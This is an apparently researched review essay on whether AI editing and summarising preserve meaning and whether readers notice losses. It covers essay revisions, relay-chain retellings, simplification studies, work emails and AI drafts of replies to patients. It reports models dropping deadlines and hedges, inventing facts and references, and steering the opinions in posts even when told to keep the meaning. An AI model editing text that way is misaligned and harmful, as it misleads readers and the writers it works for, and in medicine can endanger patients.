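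The AI revisions also moved the essays' embeddings in a common direction, which the researchers interpret as convergence on a shared meaning. Style could account for some of this shift, though how much is unclear. Under the "minimal" instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. *MixDetect* (2026) tested a detector that scores how much AI has edited a text. For all 86 of these essays, the AI-edited version scored higher than both human drafts, while the students' first and second drafts had almost identical average scores. However, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI editing did not make human texts resemble AI-written ones on standard measures of style. Editing only slightly increased the variety of their vocabulary and made their wording more predictable, whereas AI-written text is varied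 and unpredictable.

Even without the embeddings, the paper shows that models replace far more words than students do and sometimes change a writer's position when asked to fix the grammar. To support the broader claim that models change meaning more than human revision does, the paper would need to count content units across the essays.

### Improved arguments and rewritten claims

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, studied some of the same essays and came to the opposite conclusion. They asked models to improve several collections of argumentative texts, including the drafts about self-driving cars, and compared the results using 57 measures. On average, the longer texts shrank by 5% to 37%, while a collection of very short ones grew by 40%. Llama 3.1, the strongest model they tested, moved average sentiment slightly closer to neutral, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Abdulhai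 and colleagues found more positive words and more negative words after general revisions. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because increases in both kinds of word can largely cancel out in an average.

Huber and Niklaus concluded that the texts did not change semantically, but their evidence is weak. Their semantic measures cover sentiment, grammar, coherence and rhetorical structure, none of which would show that a particular claim had been removed. They acknowledge that they did not assess content.

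Of their measures, the number of premises (sentences that give reasons for a claim) is the closest to a count of content units. First drafts lost 4.9 premises on average. However, the software classified whole sentences, and Llama merged sentences about 5.5 times per essay while deleting only 0.3 sentences. Two reasons merged into one sentence would count as one premise, so much of the drop may come from merging. Huber and Niklaus also compared a sample of texts by hand and found that Llama had mostly refined what was there but sometimes invented extra references when the original cited sources.

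Scientific claims are easier to check than essays, because a table or figure either supports a claim or contradicts it. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told a model to rewrite such claims without changing the facts, with instructions that ranged from correcting grammar to adopting a more cautious tone. Eleven other models then judged each version ten times, against both the real evidence and evidence that the dataset's creators had altered to contradict the claim.

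Rewriting rarely changed accuracy by much, and grammar correction had little effect on how often the models accepted a claim. Cautious rewriting made all eleven models more likely to accept claims, and it raised acceptance of claims that the evidence contradicted by 2 to 9 percentage points. This is partly reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is compatible with more tables than "30%" is. Yet in the one model that Wu and colleagues checked, most of the effect remained after they removed rewrites with a hedge just before a number or comparison. Either the cautious tone itself influenced the model, or the remaining rewrites changed the meaning in other ways.

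Four of the researchers also read 282 rewritten claims and decided whether each kept its meaning. In doubtful cases, they used a version of the two-way entailment test, asking whether any possible evidence could support one wording and not the other. They judged the meaning preserved 81.8% of the time overall and 74.5% of the time when the instruction was to impress reviewers.

For the 109 claims that two people read, they agreed 78.9% of the time. Agreement by chance would already be high, because 83% of these judgements were "preserved". It comes to 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.718, so the usual chance-corrected measure, kappa, is

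κ = (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) = 0.25

which is low. Kappa is harsh when one answer dominates, and another measure that allows for this gave 0.71. But one judge saw a change of meaning in 5% of cases and another in 33%, so the estimate that about a fifth of rewrites changed the meaning is a rough one. It may also be too low. The guidelines treated "arguably outperforms" as equivalent to "consistently outperforms", although a writer who chose either word might object.

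AI editing also seems to alter the political opinions expressed in a text. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, report that models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when explicitly told to preserve the meaning. According to The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026), the models were asked to turn each human-written text into a better post, which is close to what people ask of a polishing tool.

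### Edits that kept the meaning

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), the largest study with a reassuring result, covered seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. It found that models retained the core content when they polished and rewrote texts, while the variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. This suggests that AI editing mainly makes people sound alike. But retaining "core content" may be a lenient standard, since the manager's polished email still contains the request for corrected budget figures, which is arguably its core, but has lost the deadline.

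Grammar-correction researchers are stricter and want a model to change only what is wrong. Models often overcorrect, meaning they also rewrite correct sentences. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) reduced overcorrection by generating several corrections of the same text and keeping the edits that most of them shared. Training can help too. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) compared 17 models and found that a model whose developers had trained it to be "strict" stayed closest to the original English texts. That model scored 0.938 for correctness, compared with 0.963 for the best model.

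The wording of the request also affects how much a model rewrites. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which changing the prompt alone switched GPT models between making minimal corrections and rewriting for fluency. Abdulhai and colleagues' prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", leaves more room for rewriting than "Correct the errors and change nothing else" would.

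Someone who wants an email to sound friendlier can't use such a strict instruction, because a friendlier tone requires different words. The edits that most clearly preserve meaning therefore barely change the tone, so they provide little evidence about the edits most likely to improve a recipient's rating.

### When the model writes the draft

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available. After collecting the essays but before analysing them, they divided the 55 into 28 light users and 27 heavy users, based on how much each person had relied on the model. The light users reported that it had generated less than 40% of their text, and their transcripts were consistent with this. Twelve of them had not used it to write any of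 the essay.

GPT-4o then classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30% would rise to about 51%.

Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been readier to let it write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 55 participants with access would have written a neutral essay anyway. If 15 of those 20 and 12 of the other 35 became heavy users, 56% of heavy users would be neutral, compared with 36% of a similar group without the model. That is a 53% relative increase, even though the model changed nobody's position. Comparing all 55 with the 45 who had no access would avoid this problem.

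The experiment also had no source text, and the questions participants answered beforehand were about AI and writing, not money and happiness. The essays may well have misrepresented what the heavy users thought, but the experiment has no record of their opinions to compare the essays with.

The same limitation applies to the paper's study of peer reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, each with one review by a person and one that a detector had classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. This is a difference of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the abstract describes it as a full point. AI-generated reviews were also 32% less likely to list clarity as a strength and more than twice as likely to list reproducibility. Differences between papers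 can't explain these results, because both kinds of review covered the same papers, but differences between reviewers could. Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may be more lenient or less interested to begin with.

### Whether anyone notices

Heavy AI users in the essay experiment found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. In Huber and Niklaus's study, two reviewers compared originals with rewrites without knowing which was which. On average, they preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, and they agreed on 66% of the texts. Nobody tested whether the preferred versions had kept the content, or whether the reviewers would have noticed if they hadn't.

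Comparing texts can estimate L, the number of items an edit lost, but not d, the share of those losses that a rater notices. d probably depends on the kind of change. Someone who saw only Claude's grammar edit could notice that the reason undermines the conclusion, but could not know that the student had written "perhaps". Someone who read only the edited essay about the accident would have no reason to doubt that the accident had haunted the student.

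## An experiment that measured both readers' ratings and what they learned

To find out whether readers notice what an AI system has removed from a text, researchers need to collect readers' ratings and also test what they know. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) did both in *Lost Before Translation*, using short texts that a language model had retold a hundred times in succession. People read either the original or the final version. Ghafouri and Ferrara concluded that the retold texts seemed more credible even though readers learned less from them. However, their data show the higher credibility and the reduced learning in different texts.

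### A hundred retellings

The procedure resembles the game of telephone. Ghafouri and Ferrara gave a text to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." They passed its answer to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 100 relays. Finally, they asked the model to share the result with a human reader. They ran 100 separate chains for each text.

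To track facts, the researchers wrote a 195-word news article about a city called Riverside that plans to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. They marked 26 items in it, including names, dates, sums, percentages, quotations, claims and hedges. On average, 8.8 of the 26 items (34%) survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays, and the average length fell to about 50 words.

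The city's name survived in every chain, while dates survived 35% of the time and the council's vote count 30%. Half of the percentages, quotations and durations were gone after one to three relays, and half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one. The hedge figure is the most relevant to ordinary AI editing, but it comes from only two hedges in one article.

The model was told to give the important parts, so it had to leave things out. The experiment therefore shows what this model drops when it shortens a text, and a polishing tool told to keep everything might drop much less. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which Llama, Mistral and Gemma models repeatedly rephrased news documents and were told to preserve the full meaning. The texts still drifted quickly from the originals, but the similarity measures also fall when only the wording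 changes. A single rewrite can lose details too. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that 91,953 AI rewrites of abstracts stayed close in meaning but lost some numbers and names.

Counting surviving items can also overstate what a text has kept. In the original article, a councillor who opposed the renovation mentioned a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The retold version that readers saw contains the phrase "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" for the libraries. Anyone searching for "40%" would count the item as kept, but an opponent's argument based on a past project has become an unattributed forecast about a new one. The retold version also gives January 2024 as the start date, though the original did not mention a year.

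### What readers remembered and how they rated the texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of five types of content. Some read originals and others read final versions. The main results, all statistically significant, were:

| Text | Measure | Original | After 100 relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library news | Factual questions answered correctly | 81% | 42% |
| Library news | Has enough information (1–7) | 3.49 | 2.86 |
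| Sweeteners, hedged original | Author is credible (1–7) | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Sweeteners, assertive original | Author is credible (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Data privacy | Presents multiple perspectives fairly (1–7) | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Job change, flat post | Feels genuine (1–7) | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Job change, excited post | Feels genuine (1–7) | 6.02 | 4.74 |

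Facts missing from the retold article account for essentially the whole fall in recall from 81% to 42%. The test had four multiple-choice questions, about the cost, the number of new jobs, the name of the councillor who doubted the timeline, and the share of residents in favour. The retold article gave the cost and the share of residents but omitted the other two facts. Its readers remembered what it contained quite well, scoring 78% and 88% on the facts it gave, compared with 2% and 1% on the facts it omitted. Their average on the two questions the article covered was 83%, close to the 81% that readers of the original scored on all four.

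The question about jobs offered "This information was not provided" as an answer, which was true of the retold article. Most of that article's readers probably chose it, since only 2% picked the right number, far fewer than would have by guessing. The scoring counted that answer as wrong, which makes sense for measuring what people learned about the libraries. But a score of 42% does not show that readers were confused.

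The size of the drop also depends on the choice of questions. Four questions about facts the retold article kept would have shown almost no difference, while four about facts it left out would have brought the score close to zero. The actual mix seems fair, and if anything lenient, because half of the questions were about facts the article kept, and by a rough count it kept only ten of the 26 items (38%).

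Readers did sense that something was missing. The sufficiency score combined two statements, one about having enough information to form an opinion and one about wanting to learn more before deciding. It fell by 0.63 points, about a tenth of the scale's range, after the article lost roughly 16 items. If each lost item lowered the score equally, by about 0.04 points, an edit that dropped three items would lower it by 0.12. A study would need about 1,500 readers per version to detect this reliably.

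Even that may be optimistic for a polished message. The retold article was 67 words long, which is obviously short for a news story, and Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that readers may take brevity as a sign that content is missing. The manager's polished email in the first section was also shorter than the original, but short emails are normal. An edit that replaced the deadline with an extra line of thanks would not shorten the email.

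Readers noticed losses more easily when asked directly about the quality that had suffered. The original text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker set out four arguments, two on each side, in 273 words. The final version listed the four topics in 33 words as a "four-pillar framework", with no argument about any of them. Ratings of whether it presented both sides fairly fell by two points, a third of the scale's range. Readers also became less confident in their own position (5.31 to 4.61), although their average support for hosting the speaker hardly changed. The text on data privacy shrank to a similar list, and readers' sense that they understood the issue fell from 4.71 to 3.39.

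This is good evidence that people can notice a drastic loss without seeing the source text, but weaker evidence that they can notice a subtle one. A reader can tell that a text names four arguments and explains none of them, but a text that explained three and never mentioned the fourth might seem balanced.

The low ratings of genuineness have little to do with polish. In one original post, someone announces a new job in Seattle and a last day at work on March 15. The final version is a memo about "a user" who will start on March 15 and needs housing near a light-rail line. The model invented the need for housing and changed the last day of the old job to the first day of the new one. Readers rated whether the memo was a genuine expression of the person's feelings, and it clearly was not. An AI tool asked to polish a post would normally keep it in the first person.

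### Whether credibility rose as substance fell

Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret these results together as showing that the retold texts lost substance but gained surface appeal. However, they asked about credibility only for the texts on sweeteners and tested factual recall only for the library article, so the experiment doesn't show that readers found any one text more credible and also learned less from it. They also write in the abstract that people rated the retold content as more polished, but they didn't ask readers about polish.

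Readers might have found the library article less credible after it lost its quotations and named sources, or more credible because it was crisp. Adding "The author of this text is credible" to that part of the survey would have settled this. It is plausible that specific questions detect losses that credibility ratings miss, but this experiment didn't test that, because no reader answered both kinds of question about the same text.

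The remaining argument depends on whether the sweetener texts lost substance, and the two cases differ. The assertive original called sweeteners "undeniably the superior substitutes for sugar" and weight loss an irrefutable fact. After 100 relays, all that remained was one sentence saying that people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight. Most of what the model removed was exaggeration, which improved the text's substance, so readers may have been right to rate its author 0.89 points more credible. They also rated its level of confidence as more appropriate (3.65 to 4.41).

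The hedged original had the opposite fault. It opened with "It is perhaps theoretically possible to view artificial sweeteners as vague alternatives to sugar", a sentence few people would write. It cited only "scattered observations" and suggested that preferences might shift elsewhere. The final version began "Recent research suggests" and stated that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. The model had made the evidence sound stronger and turned a vague possibility into a definite claim. Readers found the result more credible and much more convincing (the rating for convincingness rose from 3.28 to 4.32).

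This is the paper's best evidence that readers reward a text for unsupported additions. But it is only one text, and the retold version is also far easier to read, which could explain the higher ratings. Willingness to use sweeteners fell from 2.93 to 2.53, just short of statistical significance. The retold version was more negative about sweeteners, so readers who believed it should have become less willing to use them. This weakens Ghafouri and Ferrara's interpretation of the drop as a sign that greater credibility did not bring greater persuasion.

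Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of the sweetener text, ranging in assertiveness from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. All ten moved towards about 4.4 during the relays. The researchers showed readers only the second most hedged and the second most assertive versions. The comparison would have been fairer if they had also included one from the middle of the range, because they could then have seen whether retelling raises credibility when there is no extreme wording to remove.

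The small number of texts also limits the experiment. Each original had 100 final versions, but readers saw only one of them, so the significance tests account for differences between readers but not between chains. If the library article had come from a chain that kept the number of jobs, the recall score would probably have been about 20 percentage points higher.

### What people learn from a single AI summary

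A few studies have collected readers' ratings and tested their understanding of texts that AI had rewritten once, rather than a hundred times. They used scientific, medical and other expert texts, not messages between people, and their results conflict.

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that ratings don't reflect a difference in what readers learn. The study used 50 biomedical abstracts with plain-language summaries written by people, and GPT-4 wrote six alternative summaries of each abstract. For each summary they read, 150 online workers without medical training answered three multiple-choice questions and rated its simplicity and coherence. The workers then compared the summary with the abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was.

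No GPT-4 version got significantly higher ratings than the human summaries on any quality, and only one got a significantly lower rating, for background information. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly with the human summaries, even though the GPT-4 summaries were longer and scored as easier to read on standard formulas. When people wrote down what they remembered, the differences were not significant.

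Raters were asked specifically about informativeness and faithfulness and had the source text in front of them, but they apparently still missed the difference. The GPT-4 summaries may, however, have been just as faithful as the human ones and only harder to follow, or they may have left out the facts that the questions covered. The main comparison also included many careless responses. Of 1,346 complete responses, only 459 passed an attention check and fell within the middle half of completion times.

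In those 459 responses, people who rated a summary higher tended to answer more questions correctly. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a score roughly four or five percentage points higher, and ratings of faithfulness were the best predictor. So ratings can contain some information about understanding and still fail to distinguish two sets of summaries.

In a much larger experiment, AI simplification improved readers' understanding. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified passages, or both. The Google researchers had refined the simplifying prompt with an automatic checker that split each original into claims and penalised simplified versions that lost, added or distorted claims. They wrote the test questions without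 seeing the simplified texts, so any lost content would have counted against the tool. Accuracy was 44.3% with the original texts and 48.2% with the simplified ones. On scales from −2 to 2, simplification raised readers' confidence in their answers by 0.24 and reported ease by 0.33.

Ratings and understanding improved together overall, but the results differed by subject. Accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points for medical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. These four gains average almost seven points, well above the overall gain of 3.9, so accuracy in the other two subjects, biology and literature, must have fallen by about two points on average. A fall that small could be chance, but confidence rose significantly in both subjects, which supports the paper's conclusion that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

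*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared the short lay summaries that scientists write for the journal *PNAS* with GPT-4's summaries of the same papers. In one experiment, with 274 people, GPT-4's versions raised the perceived credibility of the scientists from 4.47 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. In the next, with 250 people and more papers, the gains in credibility and trustworthiness were not statistically significant, but people who read GPT-4's versions described the research more accurately in their own words. The credibility ratings alone would not have shown this benefit.

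That benefit has limits. Markowitz chose the pairs in which GPT-4 had simplified the vocabulary most, and language models graded the readers' accounts. The difference on the multiple-choice questions was not significant. Those questions had to be answerable from both summaries, so they tested whether readers understood the text but could not show whether one summary had left out a fact. Ghafouri and Ferrara's recall questions mostly tested whether the text still contained the facts, so a summary can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

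The effect of an AI version also depends on what it replaces. Simplifying a dense medical passage can help readers who would have understood little of the original, but readers who could follow the original have more to lose. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, perhaps because the summary left out critical details. A colleague reading a work email would usually have understood the unpolished version, and so also has more to lose from a polished one.

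Better understanding does not guarantee accurate content either. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people read three expert-written health summaries, then question a chatbot about other studies and read three summaries tailored to their questions. The tailored summaries got higher ratings and better comprehension scores. But everyone read the expert summaries first, and the chat gave people extra time with the material, so the tailoring may explain only part of the improvement. In separate tests of five models, Chan and colleagues found that personalisation could increase the risk of invented facts. The readers also rated how faithful each summary seemed, but these ratings were impressions rather than checks against the evidence.

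## Studies of workplace emails and replies to patients

Most participants in the experiments so far read a text because a researcher had asked them to, whereas people at work can leave an email unopened. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik (2026), in *Playful AI in Professional Email*, recorded what recipients did with 16,880 real emails sent by 121 employees of six companies over three weeks. Each employee wrote some emails unaided, had GPT-5 rewrite some in a playful tone, and had it rewrite others in a professional tone, in random order. Because every employee worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), an unusually charming employee could not bias the comparison by being assigned to only one of them.

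Playful emails could be written in a pirate style that opens with "Ahoy" or in a medieval style, according to Harel (2026), *מייל של בוט, שנפתח על ידי בוט, שנענה על ידי בוט*, an interview with Lazebnik for the Israeli magazine TheMarker. Playful rewriting raised positivity by 0.068 points, and professional rewriting lowered it by 0.041. Neither style significantly changed how many emails recipients opened or answered, or how quickly they did so.

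Ben-Zion and Lazebnik then compared emails from the same sender that differed in positivity. One extra point of positivity was associated with 2.05 times the odds that the recipient opened the email and 3.32 times the odds of a reply. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean 3.32 times as many replies. Harel reports that recipients answered about 14% of the most negative emails and 33% of the most positive. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik infer from this that AI editing indirectly affects what recipients do by changing the tone.

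### Why the indirect path is weaker evidence

Random assignment supports only the first half of that path. The experimenters randomly chose which emails GPT-5 would make more playful, but they did not randomly assign the rest of the variation in positivity. An employee might write cheerfully to a friend about Friday's lunch and stiffly to a supplier about an unpaid invoice, and the friend would be more likely to answer whatever the tone. Comparing emails from the same sender removes differences between senders, but not between recipients or subjects.

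People decide whether to open an email before reading it, mostly from the sender's name and the subject line, although many mail programs also show the first few words. If recipients open emails with positive text more often, part of the reason is probably something that comes with the positive text, such as a good relationship or welcome news. These would also bring more replies.

Even taken at face value, the indirect path predicts small effects. A rise of 0.068 in positivity multiplies the odds of a reply by 3.32^0.068, or 1.085. If recipients answered 25% of unaided emails (an assumed figure), they would answer 26.6% of the playful ones and, by the same calculation, 24.1% of the professional ones. With roughly 5,600 emails per condition, the difference between two reply rates has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting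 a gain of 1.6 points. The randomised comparison therefore doesn't refute the indirect path, but it makes large effects unlikely. It also doesn't support Harel's claim that reply rates plummet when people ask AI to sound professional.

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik treat rewriting by a language model as a way to change an email's tone without changing its substance. They told GPT-5 to keep the meaning, facts, names, dates and actions, and to add or omit nothing. This instruction is stricter than most in the earlier comparisons of edited texts, but it doesn't establish that the content stayed the same. The outcomes they report are positivity, opening, replying and response time, none of which would show whether a rewrite had dropped a deadline. One example in Harel's article is an email in medieval style that promises to do something when the sun rises instead of "tomorrow morning", so the recipient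 can no longer tell which day is meant.

Losing content could even raise the reply rate. The manager's colleague might write back to ask when the corrected budget is due, and that question would count as engagement in the experiment.

When researchers ask people for their opinions of work emails, those written or rewritten with AI do better. According to the University of Florida's *Research finds that AI-generated business emails are effective* (2024), almost 900 professionals found AI-generated business messages professional, confident and direct, and thought they achieved the writer's goals. In *Sound Like Me*, Edelman and Ngwe tested an Outlook feature that drafts emails in the user's own style. People said they would rather receive its rewrite than the message a person had written, and called the rewrites clearer and more concise. However, a rewrite can be more concise because it cuts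 padding or because it leaves out an instruction the reader needs.

### Longer replies and more satisfied readers

Hospitals in the United States have begun to use language models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and researchers have collected many ratings of such replies. In most of these studies, the model wrote the reply from scratch, using the patient's question and sometimes part of the medical record. Because there is no source text, researchers cannot calculate content retention, but raters can still judge whether a reply is correct and contains what the patient needed to know. The studies therefore provide evidence on whether ratings follow correctness, but little evidence on what happens when AI polishes a doctor's own words.

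Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, used 59 real messages from patients' health records. Thirty laypeople, none of them the original patients, rated their satisfaction with the replies from 1 to 5. The AI replies averaged 3.96 and the clinicians' 3.05. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers had picked the AI system whose replies clinicians rated highest, while the human replies were the ones busy clinicians had sent.

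The AI replies were also nearly six times as long, averaging 1,471 characters against the clinicians' 254. Among the clinicians' replies, an extra 199 characters (one standard deviation) was associated with 0.23 standard deviations more satisfaction. If that trend held across the difference between the two averages, about six standard deviations in length, it would probably explain more than the whole gap in satisfaction. But few if any clinicians wrote replies that long, and length made no significant difference among the AI replies. We therefore can't use statistical adjustment to estimate how readers would have rated a 254-character AI reply. Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity puts readers off, which seems the most natural explanation.

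Readers may have been right to prefer the longer replies. A longer reply has room for sympathy, but also for an explanation of the test result and advice on when to call again, so this preference doesn't show that they valued tone over substance.

Kim and colleagues also note that laypeople's satisfaction did not necessarily match clinicians' ratings. Laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's replies about cardiology, whereas clinicians gave the highest scores to replies about endocrinology. This is weak evidence of a mismatch. Satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference of 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.24, so the order could easily be reversed in another sample. With only three specialties, two unrelated rankings would put different specialties first two thirds of the time. Clinicians also rated both information quality and empathy highest in endocrinology,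 so even a real mismatch would not show that laypeople had favored tone over substance. Comparing the ratings reply by reply would be much more informative.

### Disclosure in replies to patients

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of being told who wrote it. Their 1,455 respondents, nearly all current or former patients of Duke University's health system, read replies to three invented messages: a request for a refill, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote one reply to each message, and GPT-3.5 wrote another. The researchers tested each reply with a statement that a person had written it, with a statement that AI had, and with no statement, so some of the statements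 were false.

Respondents preferred the AI replies regardless of who was named as the writer. On five-point scales, the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. Naming AI as the writer lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a person, and by 0.09 compared with naming no one.

A correctly labelled AI reply would score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labelled human reply, although the abstract could suggest that patients prefer human replies once they know who wrote them. The 0.13-point penalty for the AI label is an average over replies written by AI and by humans. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had really written the reply, so the effects of label and authorship can be added to give the 0.17-point estimate. The penalty is about 3% of the scale's range,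 far less than the 18% for the labelled apology from John, the fictional friend. The apology's penalty is probably larger because people want a friend's own remorse, while the information they want from a clinic is still useful when someone else supplies it.

The largest gain was in feeling cared for, so tone may have contributed to the higher ratings. The AI replies also tended to be longer and more detailed, so ratings of usefulness may have risen because the replies were more useful or because a caring reply seems more useful. Physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy and made small changes before anyone rated them, so the experiment could not test whether patients would have noticed a mistake. The experiment also used only three pairs of replies.

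### Pooled empathy ratings without pooled accuracy

Raters in many studies also preferred AI replies when asked about empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the systematic review cited earlier, pooled four of these studies, with 2,604 evaluations, and found a standardised mean difference of 1.02 in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). This is the difference between the average ratings, divided by the ratings' standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply scored higher for empathy than about 85% of the physicians' replies.

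The size of the gap varied a good deal. The review gives an I² of 73%, which means that most of the variation between the four results reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. The most striking result comes from the study of 195 forum questions, in which clinicians found 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic and 4.6% of the physicians'. (The review calls this an odds ratio of about 9.8, but 9.8 is the ratio of the two percentages. The odds ratio is about 17.)

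There is no pooled figure for accuracy to compare with the 1.02, because the reviewers looked for effects on communication and excluded studies that measured only technical accuracy. Of the 58 papers they read in full, they excluded 18 because the outcomes, such as diagnostic accuracy alone, were unrelated to communication. They warn that models sometimes give inaccurate advice and recommend that physicians check it, but their data cannot show whether the more empathetic replies were also more accurate.

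*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of replies to patients, many of which assessed accuracy. In one, 16 primary care physicians scored AI drafts higher than human replies for communication style and about the same for information quality. In another, urologists found chatbots about as accurate as urologists, but more complete and more empathetic. These results suggest that AI's higher ratings for tone are not simply due to more accurate information.

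AI does not always do better on tone, though. In a dermatology study in the same review, physicians and non-physicians mostly preferred the physicians' replies to ChatGPT's and rated them higher for empathy as well as accuracy. In another study, researchers read GPT-3.5's replies to angry or upset messages from patients and concluded that the replies could escalate an emotional conversation.

### Whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts

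A smaller group of studies looked for specific faults in the drafts. Hu and colleagues describe one in which radiation oncologists examined GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The drafts contained more educational material than the physicians' own replies but fewer direct instructions, a loss similar to the manager's missing deadline. A patient who needs to go to hospital tonight may get a clear and considerate account of possible side effects without being told to go.

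Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with physicians' replies in 146,000 real patient portal conversations. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Physicians' replies are an imperfect standard, since a draft can differ from one and be better. But skipping a question is serious if the answer would have changed the advice.

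Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch such faults before a reply goes out. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians, who reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a misspelled drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

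At least 13 of the 20 physicians left any given error uncorrected, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, so d, the formula's term for the share of faults that a reader notices, would be about a third for trained doctors who could read the patient's question. The true figure might be somewhat higher, since a physician could notice a misspelling and let it pass. The experiment also had no group working without drafts, so it doesn't show how many of these physicians would have recognised the blood clot unaided.

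The physicians still rated the drafts favourably. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were empathetic, 75% that they were safe and 70% that they were accurate. They were rating the whole set, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error, so a favourable rating is defensible. But a physician who had missed three errors out of four had little reason to give a lower score. Asking for a separate accuracy rating doesn't help much if the rater hasn't found the mistakes.

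Errors would probably be rarer in a clinic than four in 18, which could make physicians less watchful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts in the study had already had this effect.

### Laypeople who rated inaccurate medical answers

Patients have less to go on than their doctors. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, by now a very old model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers sorted the answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). In the main experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. The averages were:

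| Measure | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers did at least as well as the doctors' on every measure, although only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. All three groups of answers averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length can't explain this, though it might explain the result in Kim and colleagues' study. Automated sentiment scores didn't differ significantly either.

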